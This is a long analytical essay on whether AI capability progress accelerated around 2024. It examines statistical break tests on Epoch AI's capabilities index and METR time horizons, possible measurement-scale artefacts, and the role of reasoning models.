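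O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) report in *Testing Parameter Stability* that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent, meaning that they drift slowly instead of fluctuating, and when the size of the errors varies. They studied models in which past values help predict present ones, but both conditions also hold for the ECI fit. Its explanatory variable is time, which only increases, and the average squared gap is more than seven times as large before the break as after it.

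The uneven errors matter little here. If the break date is fixed, the estimated change in slope is 7.1 points a year, with a standard error of 2.3, or 2.1 using a formula that allows for uneven errors. The worst-fitting early models have little influence on the estimated change. O'Reilly and Whelan's general remedy is a "wild bootstrap", which calculates thresholds from simulated data with the same uneven errors. Nobody seems to have published one for the ECI.

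### Records that depend on each other

These tests also assume that each record is a separate piece of evidence. OpenAI made 10 of the 17 models, and some are variants of others. For example, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computing time for each answer. If o3 scored above the trend, o3-pro was likely to as well.

It is hard to tell how strong the dependence is from only 17 records. The distances of successive records from the fitted lines have a correlation of about 0.23, almost entirely because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both far above the line. If this correlation is real, the records contain about as much information as 11 independent ones, and F should be closer to 6 than to 10, which would be too low to pass once the search is taken into account. The correlation could also be due to chance, so dependence is a reason to doubt the evidence for a break but doesn't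 refute it.

Epoch AI's bootstrap does not solve this problem. Epoch drew new sets of 17 records at random, allowing repeats, and the joined lines had the lower AIC in 90% of them. But such a set contains only about 11 different records on average, and the rest are copies. AIC counts each copy as new evidence, so its penalty for extra parameters is too light and the more flexible curve gets the lower AIC too often. For its slope intervals, Epoch used a bootstrap that resamples all the models. This is better, but it still treats two versions of the same model as unrelated.

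METR calculated its published intervals by resampling tasks and attempts but not models, so the intervals do not show how much the doubling time might have differed if companies had released other models or released the same ones on other dates.

Repeated attempts by one model at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so they add less information than an equal number of independent attempts would. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian calculate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. METR's bootstrap largely allows for this because it resamples whole tasks, but an analyst who treated every attempt as a separate observation would get confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

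### Lucky records and shared errors

A model is more likely to set a record if its score is too high by chance. The higher score of two equally good models is on average about 0.6 standard errors too high, and the highest of ten is about 1.5 standard errors too high. If chance raised every record by the same amount, the slope would not change. It could create a false speed-up only if it raised recent records more, for example because more companies now compete for the lead.

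On the ECI this effect is probably small. Recent scores have standard errors of about one point, so going from two contenders to ten would add about one point to the record. By comparison, the joined lines were more than 11 points above an extension of the old slope by November 2025. Early scores are also much less precise, so luck may have raised the early records more than the recent ones, which would hide a speed-up.

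Luck affects individual time horizons more. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of late 2025. Succeeding on one or two more of those tasks was enough to lengthen a model's horizon markedly.

The errors in models' estimated horizons are also related, because all the models attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they completed. Shared errors hardly change the slope of a single line through the whole period, but they can affect the evidence for a break. The horizons of GPT-4's generation depend mostly on tasks of a few minutes, and those of 2025 models on tasks of an hour or more. If the tasks in only one of these ranges are unusually hard or easy for models, the error shifts one part of the trend and bends the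 line.

The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian changes the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moves some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. Most of the record-setting models with horizons in that range came out between March 2023 and mid-2024, just before or around the supposed break.

### Informal tests on METR's data

Several people have looked for a break in METR's series. One analyst on an online forum fitted a straight line and two joined lines to the logarithm of the record horizons, and the joined lines had the lower BIC. The analyst then repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points, and the joined lines still usually had the lower BIC.

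A commenter experienced with such fits warned that the point where two lines meet is rarely stable, especially when their slopes are similar, and asked for the spread of break dates. The median was 2024.31 (late April 2024), and half of the dates fell within about eleven weeks, between 2024.14 and 2024.35. The 5th percentile was much earlier, at 2023.00, while the 95th was 2024.36, four months before o1-preview. The latest plausible date therefore looked much better determined than the earliest.

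The actual uncertainty is larger, because the reduced datasets share most of their points. For well-behaved estimates, the spread after removing a fifth of the data is about half of the real sampling error. Break dates are not especially well behaved, so doubling the spread gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty. Doubling it moves the late end only to about the end of May 2024, still before o1-preview. It also moves the 25th percentile from February 2024 back to the end of 2023. Another commenter, judging from the plot, thought one could safely move the break to mid-2024.

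Others objected to BIC itself. One noted that two lines can always fit better than one, if only by using the second to hit the last point exactly. The analyst replied that BIC penalises the extra parameters for this reason. The commenter still considered the penalty arbitrary, and suggested stating in advance how plausible a break is, for example 4 to 1 against, and updating those odds with the data. Epoch AI's Bayes factor of 5.7 for the ECI would turn even odds into an 85% probability of a break. Odds of 4 to 1 against would become 1.4 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 59%, so the BIC comparison can't settle the matter for someone who began as a sceptic.

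*I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* adds a quadratic to the comparison. On METR's record horizons, the quadratic fits much better than a straight line, and two joined lines have a lower AIC than either. The best-fitting break is in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons. The post relies on plain AIC, which penalizes the joined lines' extra parameters too little when the data cover so few AI models.

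### Exponential, superexponential or break?

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is the most thorough comparison of curves on METR's data. It estimates models' abilities, tasks' difficulties and the trend together, rather than estimating each model's horizon first and then fitting a line. It tries four shapes for the trend in ability, where a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially. On the newer suite, the four shapes predict results left out of the fit almost equally well, with log-probability scores that differ by at most about 6 points. But they give very different forecasts of when models will reach a horizon of one month or of 125 years.

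| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

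The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed the initial assumption about that date, so they contain almost no information about it. They are evidence against slowing growth, at least within the power-law model, which allows growth to slow but bends upwards when fitted to the data.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the newer suite leaves out the early models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. The author then added the older data. This made the four curves even harder to separate, with a difference of at most about 3 points, but it also revealed a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. A comparison restricted to the newer suite provides little evidence about a break in early 2024, because that suite has few models from before then.

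The author did not fit two joined lines, because the computation takes too long. Korenblit, a data science student, did so in a follow-up comment and found a break in early 2024. When the two models were blended to predict as well as possible, the joined lines received 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. These weights are not probabilities that a model is true. Korenblit describes the result as "a lean, not a clear win" and notes that the two models fit almost equally well.

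Epoch AI's April 2026 forecasting test also left unclear whether progress followed a smooth curve or had a break. The shape of the trend also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues, partly from AIC, that a horizon measured relative to human performance grows hyperbolically, but that METR's version, which requires the same success rate at every task length, probably grows exponentially.

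### A slowdown hidden in the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve just as well, which would mean that progress had begun to level off. They fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function used in METR's success curves, and γ is the ceiling. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows afterwards. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past when the paper appeared.

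The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minutes, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts the same for every model. In minutes, it is less than a second for GPT-2 and about half an hour for GPT-5, so the last few models determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves were optimised for different things. They also say that data alone can't rule out either shape, and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

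Later models have ruled out this S-curve. The record horizon was around 100 minutes in June 2025, so a curve that was at its halfway point then has a ceiling of around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours on the newer suite. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling remains possible, because an S-curve looks like an exponential when it is far below its ceiling.

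Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation for the shape of the trend. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Base ability grows fastest in November 2024 and the reasoning boost in June 2026. Overall growth can then look exponential, which is a straight line on METR's chart, even as one component slows and the other takes over. The model fits METR's data better with S-curves (a mean squared error of 204) than with exponentials (2,875), but its extra parameters make it easy to fit 15 points. If the model is right, a break in the trend could be temporary.

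### How many analyses were possible?

An analyst looking for a speed-up can choose the measure, the success rate, the first and last model, the suite, the rule for picking records and the curve to fit. If there were no speed-up, five independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The analyses of AI progress are not independent, so the 23% figure does not apply to them exactly, but they are not single tests planned in advance either.

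Some of these choices hardly matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that capping tasks at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by 10–15%. That is less than a quarter of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the recent rate. The choice of starting date and task suite affects the measured rate much more.

Selective reporting does not seem to be a serious problem. METR published doubling times for three starting dates on both suites, and Epoch AI reported the measure on which it found no speed-up. Reuse of the same data is a bigger concern. METR noticed faster growth among 2024 models, and most later tests include those same models, so they are partly detecting the pattern that prompted them.

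Models released after the claim provide a fairer test. When METR published its first trend in March 2025, the latest record on its chart was held by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer suite. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after that model, had a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling every 113 days. At METR's long-run rate, the horizon would have reached only about 150 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon was instead 170 minutes, the low end of its interval, the doubling time would be 182 days, not far from the long-run rate.

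The ECI passed a similar test. Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis ended in December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro held the record. In the September 2026 edition of the index, the record rose from Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in under seven months, or about 17 points a year. A straight line fitted to the original 17 records rises by 10.9 points a year.

### Three claims of different strength

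The best-supported claim is that the rate changed. Of the three descriptions of the ECI, a constant rate fits worst even after the small-sample correction, and the later models provide a separate test because they were not part of the data that suggested a speed-up. A sceptic could still reject any one of these tests, but chance could explain all the results only if random scatter made progress look faster in both the original data and the later models, on two measures that draw on different tasks.

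The claim that the rate changed in April 2024 is much weaker. A smooth acceleration fits the ECI almost as well as a break. Even if there was a break, the 17 records don't determine its date precisely. Moving the break to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, raises the AIC by only 2.4. At the usual 95% level, the data are compatible with any break date from about September 2023 to mid-November 2024, assuming independent errors.

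The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, though it depends little on where in that range the break falls. For any of those dates, progress on the ECI is about 1.8 to 2 times as fast after the break as before. Epoch AI's interval for the speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3.1, mostly because the early scores are few and imprecise. On METR's data, Epoch AI finds a factor of 1.4 and METR's own doubling times imply 2.2, while Korenblit's two slopes, 0.41 and 3.14, differ by a factor of more than seven. If progress instead accelerated smoothly, no single factor describes the change, and the measured speed-up depends on which two periods an analyst compares.

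## Could the measuring scale itself produce the break?

Statistical tests for a break assume that a ten-point gain on the ECI, or one doubling of the time horizon, represents as much progress in 2025 as in 2022. If it doesn't, the measured trend can show a break even if AI models improved at a constant rate.

An essay on an online forum argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no natural unit. The step from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as the step from 100°C to 120°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Test scores don't work this way. A student who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who scores 4, but nobody would call the first student 50% better. Similarly, benchmarks can rank AI models without showing how far apart they are, and a claim that progress became twice as fast depends on those distances.

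### How a stretched scale bends a line

Suppose two analysts measure the same models. Scale B agrees with scale A up to 120, then counts every further point double.

| End of year | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 |

Both scales rank the models identically. Progress is steady on scale A and doubles in speed after year 2 on scale B. An analyst who uses the wrong scale could therefore see a false speed-up or miss a real one.

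The measured speed-up equals the real speed-up multiplied by how much the scale stretches above the break. If 1.85 points above the break represented as much progress as one point below it, the scale would account for all of Epoch AI's measured 1.85-fold speed-up.

### What makes ECI points equal

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI is linear, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the logistic curve in the index's formula. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts about as much as going from 88% to 95%. If scores instead rose with ability in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would count more than three times as much.

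Ho and colleagues found that such a straight line fitted about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). We therefore can't tell from the benchmark scores which curve is right. The paper reports no search for a break using the straight line. The essay's author expects the speed-up to remain under a different curve, because the broad picture hardly depends on the exact distances between scores. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97.

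A more serious assumption is that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve and differ only in difficulty and slope. Suppose we compress the ECI above 129, its level at Epoch AI's estimated break, until the trend is straight. Benchmarks that only distinguish models below 129 would be unaffected, and those that only distinguish models above it would fit exactly as well as before, with a steeper slope. We can therefore tell the original and compressed scales apart only with benchmarks that distinguish models on both sides of 129, whose curves would need a kink there on the compressed scale.

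The evidence that points are equal across the break therefore comes more from benchmarks that cover a wide range of ability, such as WeirdML, than from narrow ones, such as ARC-AGI. But *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that when a benchmark's questions vary greatly in difficulty, few of them test any particular level, so its results are noisy. Early models also have few scores, and GPT-4's wide interval includes the level of the break.

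The fitting method may also stretch the scale. Ho and colleagues used a small penalty that pulls the estimated parameters towards zero. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones with the penalty, and about twice as steep without it. If the penalty makes the newer benchmarks' slopes too shallow, the index converts each gain on them into too many points. If all of that difference carried over, the index would overstate recent gains by about a third, and correcting for this would reduce a speed-up of 1.85 to about 1.4. This is only a rough calculation, because the penalty also affects the ability scores.

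According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index's newer Bayesian version still pulls slopes towards a typical value, but it estimates from the data how strongly to do so. Repeating the search for a break on the new index would show how much the old penalty affected the original result.

The search can also detect a speed-up that didn't happen, even when nothing is wrong with the scale. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results for models whose ability never sped up, and their method detected a speed-up in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence. On real data, their version of the index sped up by a factor of 1.95, or about 1.7 when they included models from before 2023.

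### A changing mix of benchmarks

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. The last criterion makes the choice of benchmarks depend on what current models can do. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that companies trained reasoning models in.

Such a shift could make the index steeper even if no ability improved faster than before. Suppose ability in mathematics and coding rises by 15 points a year throughout, and all other ability by 5. The index rises by 7.5 points a year if mathematics and coding make up a quarter of it, and by 12.5 if they make up three quarters. Moving from the first mix to the second would look like a speed-up of two thirds.

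Nobody sets weights for each field in the ECI, but fields with more benchmarks count for more. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Older models mostly have scores on older benchmarks, so their place on the scale depends on a different mix of skills than a recent model's does.

Ho and colleagues ran two reassuring checks, but neither tests this explanation. In one, they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, against 0.55 with every benchmark included, so the overall rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But dropping benchmarks at random doesn't remove the shift towards mathematics and coding, and they checked only the overall rate, not the break.

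The other check was for signs that developers train for particular tests. It compared benchmarks for which leading developers publish their results with benchmarks for which they don't. Models did slightly better on the first group, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. All of these benchmarks date from 2024 or later, so the comparison can't show whether old and new ones differ.

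An index could also give each model several ability scores, which would show changes in the mix of abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four. Its results were less stable, with four of the ten runs settling on a second solution that moved the projected dates for overtaking people by months or years. Estimating four abilities takes more data than estimating one, and many models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

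### Are long tasks harder in proportion to their length?

A changing mix of tests is less of a problem for time horizons, because METR gives models since GPT-4 the same tasks within each version of its suite. But METR's success curve uses the logarithm of task length, which treats each doubling in length as the same increase in difficulty, and that may be wrong.

Suppose that each doubling of a task's length up to 16 minutes makes it one unit harder for AI, and each doubling beyond that adds only half a unit. If models gain two units of ability a year, their horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 16 minutes, and every three months after that. Growth in the horizon would speed up even though ability improved steadily. The record horizon passed 16 minutes in mid-2024, close to the supposed break.

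Length might become a worse guide to difficulty as tasks get longer, because a long task may contain more work of the same kind instead of harder work. METR observes that AI agents look up fewer things than people do and can often write code in one go. If looking things up takes a larger share of people's time on long tasks, those tasks will be easier for AI than their length suggests.

On the other hand, long tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If one error is enough to fail, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 30-step task in 40% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 74%. The essay suggests, based on this effect, that the 2024 bend comes from combining two kinds of task. METR's suite joins the very short SWAA tasks to longer HCAST tasks with many steps. The many-step tasks should separate models more sharply, and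 the share of the whole suite that the best models complete began to rise faster at around 25%, roughly where the SWAA tasks run out.

The timing fits poorly, however. GPT-4 already solved nearly all the SWAA tasks in March 2023, a year before the estimated break in the ECI. METR also found that leaving those tasks out changes its horizon estimates by less than 10%. The seam could affect the trend since 2019, but it can hardly explain why models of 2025 improved on GPT-4 so quickly. Difficulty could still rise unevenly within the longer tasks.

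### METR's check on its own assumptions

In one documented case, METR's method exaggerated the trend. Until METR removed it in March 2026, a penalty subtracted β², the square of the success curve's steepness, from the measure of fit, which favoured curves that were too flat.

The penalty mattered most for the strongest models. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so few results show where these models start to fail most of the time. The penalty flattened their fitted curves, which then reached 50% success at a greater task length. It tended to shorten the horizons of weak models, so it exaggerated growth at both ends of the series. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months.

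METR then tested assumptions that were reasonable but not the only possible ones. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at everything under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

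Other curves handle these failures differently. One sets a minimum failure rate of one attempt in 200 for every model, however easy the task, and another gives all models the same slope. For recent models, such alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The shared-slope version best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

Errors in the human times also push recent horizons up. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The times for the tasks listed as longest are probably too high, because an unusually long time is often partly an error. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to no noise. This lowered the standard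 estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

Growth would still be fast after even the largest of these corrections. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was 108 days. It would be 117 days if Opus 4.6's horizon were 35% shorter and 130 days if it were 60% shorter, both well below METR's long-run figure of about 200 days. METR found that noise in the human times made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so these problems cast more doubt on the steep growth at the end of the series than on a break in 2024.

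METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. It also calls the time a task takes humans "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard it is for AI.

### Independent confirmation or a shared artefact?

The ECI and METR's horizons both rose faster from 2024, but according to the essay, they may agree because they share a distortion. In both measures, the newest models are judged mostly on problems that take many steps, while older models are judged more on simpler ones. Both also use the same kind of S-shaped curve. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no speed-up, which fits this explanation, though its early data are sparse.

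The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues used ability scores from benchmarks to predict the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85. The measures could agree because they share a distortion or because both measure the same thing well.

The strongest reply is that a time horizon is measured in a unit that means something outside the test. METR describes it as an amount of human labour. The claim that the horizon doubled more often after 2024 is about the length of tasks, so it can be true whether or not ability has a natural unit. Long tasks might be easier than they look, but models that can do them still get the work done.

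That reply works only for the literal claim about task lengths. Opus 4.6's horizon is 719 minutes, more than twice the 293 minutes the essay gives for Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to horizon length, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. Few people would accept this, which is why analysts count doublings instead. Treating each doubling as an equal advance in capability is a further assumption, and measuring in human hours does not justify it.

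The measures are also built differently. Ho and colleagues' index did not include METR's tasks, and it uses no human times. A change in the mix of benchmarks could steepen the ECI without affecting a horizon measured on a fixed set of tasks. The horizon could steepen if difficulty rises unevenly with task length, but this would not directly affect the ECI. If both bends are artefacts, either two separate distortions happened to appear in the same year, or the move to many-step problems caused both. The second explanation is plausible enough that the agreement between the measures should count for less than two independent findings. But neither distortion has been shown to be large enough to produce the whole speed-up.

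The essay's author concedes that difficult work may depend more on reasoning than easy work does. If so, an index that gives reasoning more weight at higher levels would be tracking capability rather than distorting it.

### Tests that could tell them apart

The most direct test is to give old and new models the same benchmarks. Researchers could run GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on tests from 2025, run recent models on older tests where scores can still rise, and rebuild the index from only the benchmarks that every model took. If the bend remained, a change in the mix of benchmarks could not have caused it. METR's enlarged suite is a partial precedent. Its new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and made the speed-up larger. The benchmarks would have to cover a wide range of difficulty, because researchers would learn little about a model that scored zero on every new test.

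Other checks need no new runs. A reader replying to the essay proposed refitting the ECI with different curves, with only the benchmarks that existed before each model, or with separate slopes for benchmarks released before and after each model. The essay's author expects the speed-up to shrink only slightly if the refit uses only earlier benchmarks, and would not treat its survival as proof. But if the speed-up vanished under a small change of curve, that would be strong evidence of an artefact. Another option is to keep the shares of mathematics and coding constant over time.

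For time horizons, the key test is to estimate how difficult each task is for AI separately from how long it takes people. METR lists this among the changes it has not yet made. If difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. If difficulty rises more slowly above about 15 minutes, some of the measured speed-up comes from the tasks. The test would still not provide a natural unit, because the difficulty estimates would also depend on an assumed curve.

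Comparing companies that reached an ECI of 129 in different years could help separate a stretched scale from a change in how the industry trains models. A stretched scale should make each company's progress look faster when its models pass the same level, whether in 2024 or 2026, while a change in training should speed up progress at about the same time at every level. The catch-up by OpenAI's competitors in 2023 suggests that scores below 129 can rise about as fast as those above it.

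## Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

Reasoning models arrived in 2024 and scored higher than other models from the start, which makes them the obvious explanation for the speed-up but doesn't show that they caused it. On the ECI, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models began in September 2024 at 137.3, almost five points above its line for non-reasoning models (132.6). The two groups may also differ in size, training data and cost, which could explain some of the gap.

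### The jump within model families

A fairer comparison is between related models from the same developer, only one of which was trained to reason at length. The scores below come from the September 2026 edition of the ECI.

| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview (September 2024) | 129.1 and 135.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 133.1 and 139.7 | 6.6 |
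| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 135.2 and 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 134.3 and 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 and 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 140.6 and 146.1 | 5.5 |

The average gap is 5.5 points, close to the gap between Epoch AI's two lines. The Qwen pair is the cleanest comparison, because Alibaba released both models on the same day and they are the same size. In the Claude and Kimi pairs, the two models came out about four months apart, so part of each gap is ordinary progress.

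Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same jump in scores. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimated how the scores of OpenAI's GPT models rise with pretraining compute, and from that calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Other comparisons also gave gains of roughly tenfold, although the estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to a model's training compute.

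The gains were uneven. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks where it could compare such pairs. Reasoning helped a lot on contest mathematics but hardly at all on a creative writing test or on guessing where a photo was taken. This fits the argument in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* that the main effect will be on abstract problems whose answers are easy to check. But reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, so ease of checking explains only part of the pattern.

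### A break before the first reasoning model

The timing fits less well. Epoch AI's best-fitting break in the ECI is in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and the break's entire 90% interval also falls before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says the change "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models. Only the break in METR's data, in October 2024, comes after o1-preview.

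The early date may partly be a side effect of fitting two lines that have to meet. Suppose progress had followed the separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models exactly, with a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024. The reasoning line is steeper by 7.8 points a year, so extended backwards, it meets the other line 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A jump caused by reasoning models can therefore look like a break several months before the first reasoning model came out.

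The models released before o1-preview avoid this problem, but there are few of them. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, the record rose by 3.5 points in less than four months, or about 11 points a year. But that 3.5-point rise is only half the width of the confidence interval for Claude 3 Opus's score. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by only 3 points a year.

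Later non-reasoning models are better evidence that something besides reasoning had changed. They gained about 11 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.6) to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (137.6). A line fitted through all eight non-reasoning records from that period gives almost the same rate, 10.7. If the baseline leaves out the flat year after GPT-4, reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning ones, rather than 2.2 times. The September 2024 jump is about five points with either baseline.

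Reasoning research may have contributed to these gains too. DeepSeek trained V3, which counts as a non-reasoning model, partly on the output of an early version of R1. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. It could have applied what it learned to other models before releasing o1-preview. So the gains in non-reasoning models are evidence against a speed-up that began with o1-preview, but weaker evidence against one that began with the methods behind it.

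### Five possible causes

Epoch AI warns that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Within a few months, companies began using more computation at answer time, relying more on reinforcement learning and releasing models that write out their reasoning. Better data, larger budgets and training for agent tasks may also have caused the speed-up. Each of these causes should leave a somewhat different pattern in the data.

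| Possible cause | When progress should speed up | Where the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning before visible chains of thought | By about mid-2024 | Programming and mathematics |
| More computation at answer time | In September 2024, as a jump | Problems with many steps |
| Better training data | Gradually, in all kinds of models | Most benchmarks |
| Larger training budgets | When much larger models come out | Most benchmarks |
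| Training aimed at agent tasks | As companies start to focus on agents | Time horizons |

The usual example of early reinforcement learning is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered directly but was unusually good at software engineering. According to *AI Doubling Rate*, its time horizon on METR's original suite was 18.7 minutes, about twice GPT-4o's, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. o1-preview added only about three minutes to the record. But on the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by only 1.2 points, and o1-mini then beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points.

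That is what we would expect if Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, but we are inferring this from the model's results. METR's extra work on the scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have raised the model's horizon. An older kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer, cannot explain the timing, because OpenAI had already used it in InstructGPT, released in January 2022.

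The best evidence on the effect of computation at answer time comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that training and longer reasoning each contributed about half of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But even without extended reasoning, the newer model wrote two to three times as much text as the older one. To correct for this, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its output and read off the score it should get at the older model's length. He credited training only with the difference between that score and the older model's.

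| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in percentage points | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares depend on a straight trend line, which cannot continue all the way to 0% or 100%, and on the assumption that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning was still important because, as Ord says, it taught the model to make productive use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Together, the two causes produced a jump when reasoning models arrived.

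Better training data could explain why models that didn't reason also improved. For example, Microsoft's Phi models are known for their carefully filtered and synthetic training text. Phi-3-medium scored 121.0 in April 2024, and Phi-4, which is the same size, scored 131.0 less than eight months later. But Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, had already scored nine points higher than its equally large predecessor from nine months earlier. Better data can therefore explain fast progress more easily than a speed-up, which would require data to have improved faster than before.

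More training compute is the least convincing explanation for the speed-up. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more compute than o1 or o3-mini, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, while o1 scored 142.7 and o3-mini scored 141.5. If total training compute had driven the speed-up, GPT-4.5 should have scored highest of the three.

If training for agent tasks caused the speed-up, that would help explain why WeirdML, which gives models no external tools, showed none. But progress on Epoch AI's mathematics index sped up too, and answering a contest problem does not require an agent. On METR's tasks, agent training may have added to the effect of reasoning, but no published comparison separates the two.

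### A one-time gain or a faster rate?

A company can make a model reason ten times longer, but repeating that increase soon becomes expensive. Unlike training, which the company pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost every time someone uses the model. If most recent progress came from longer reasoning, progress should slow as these costs rise.

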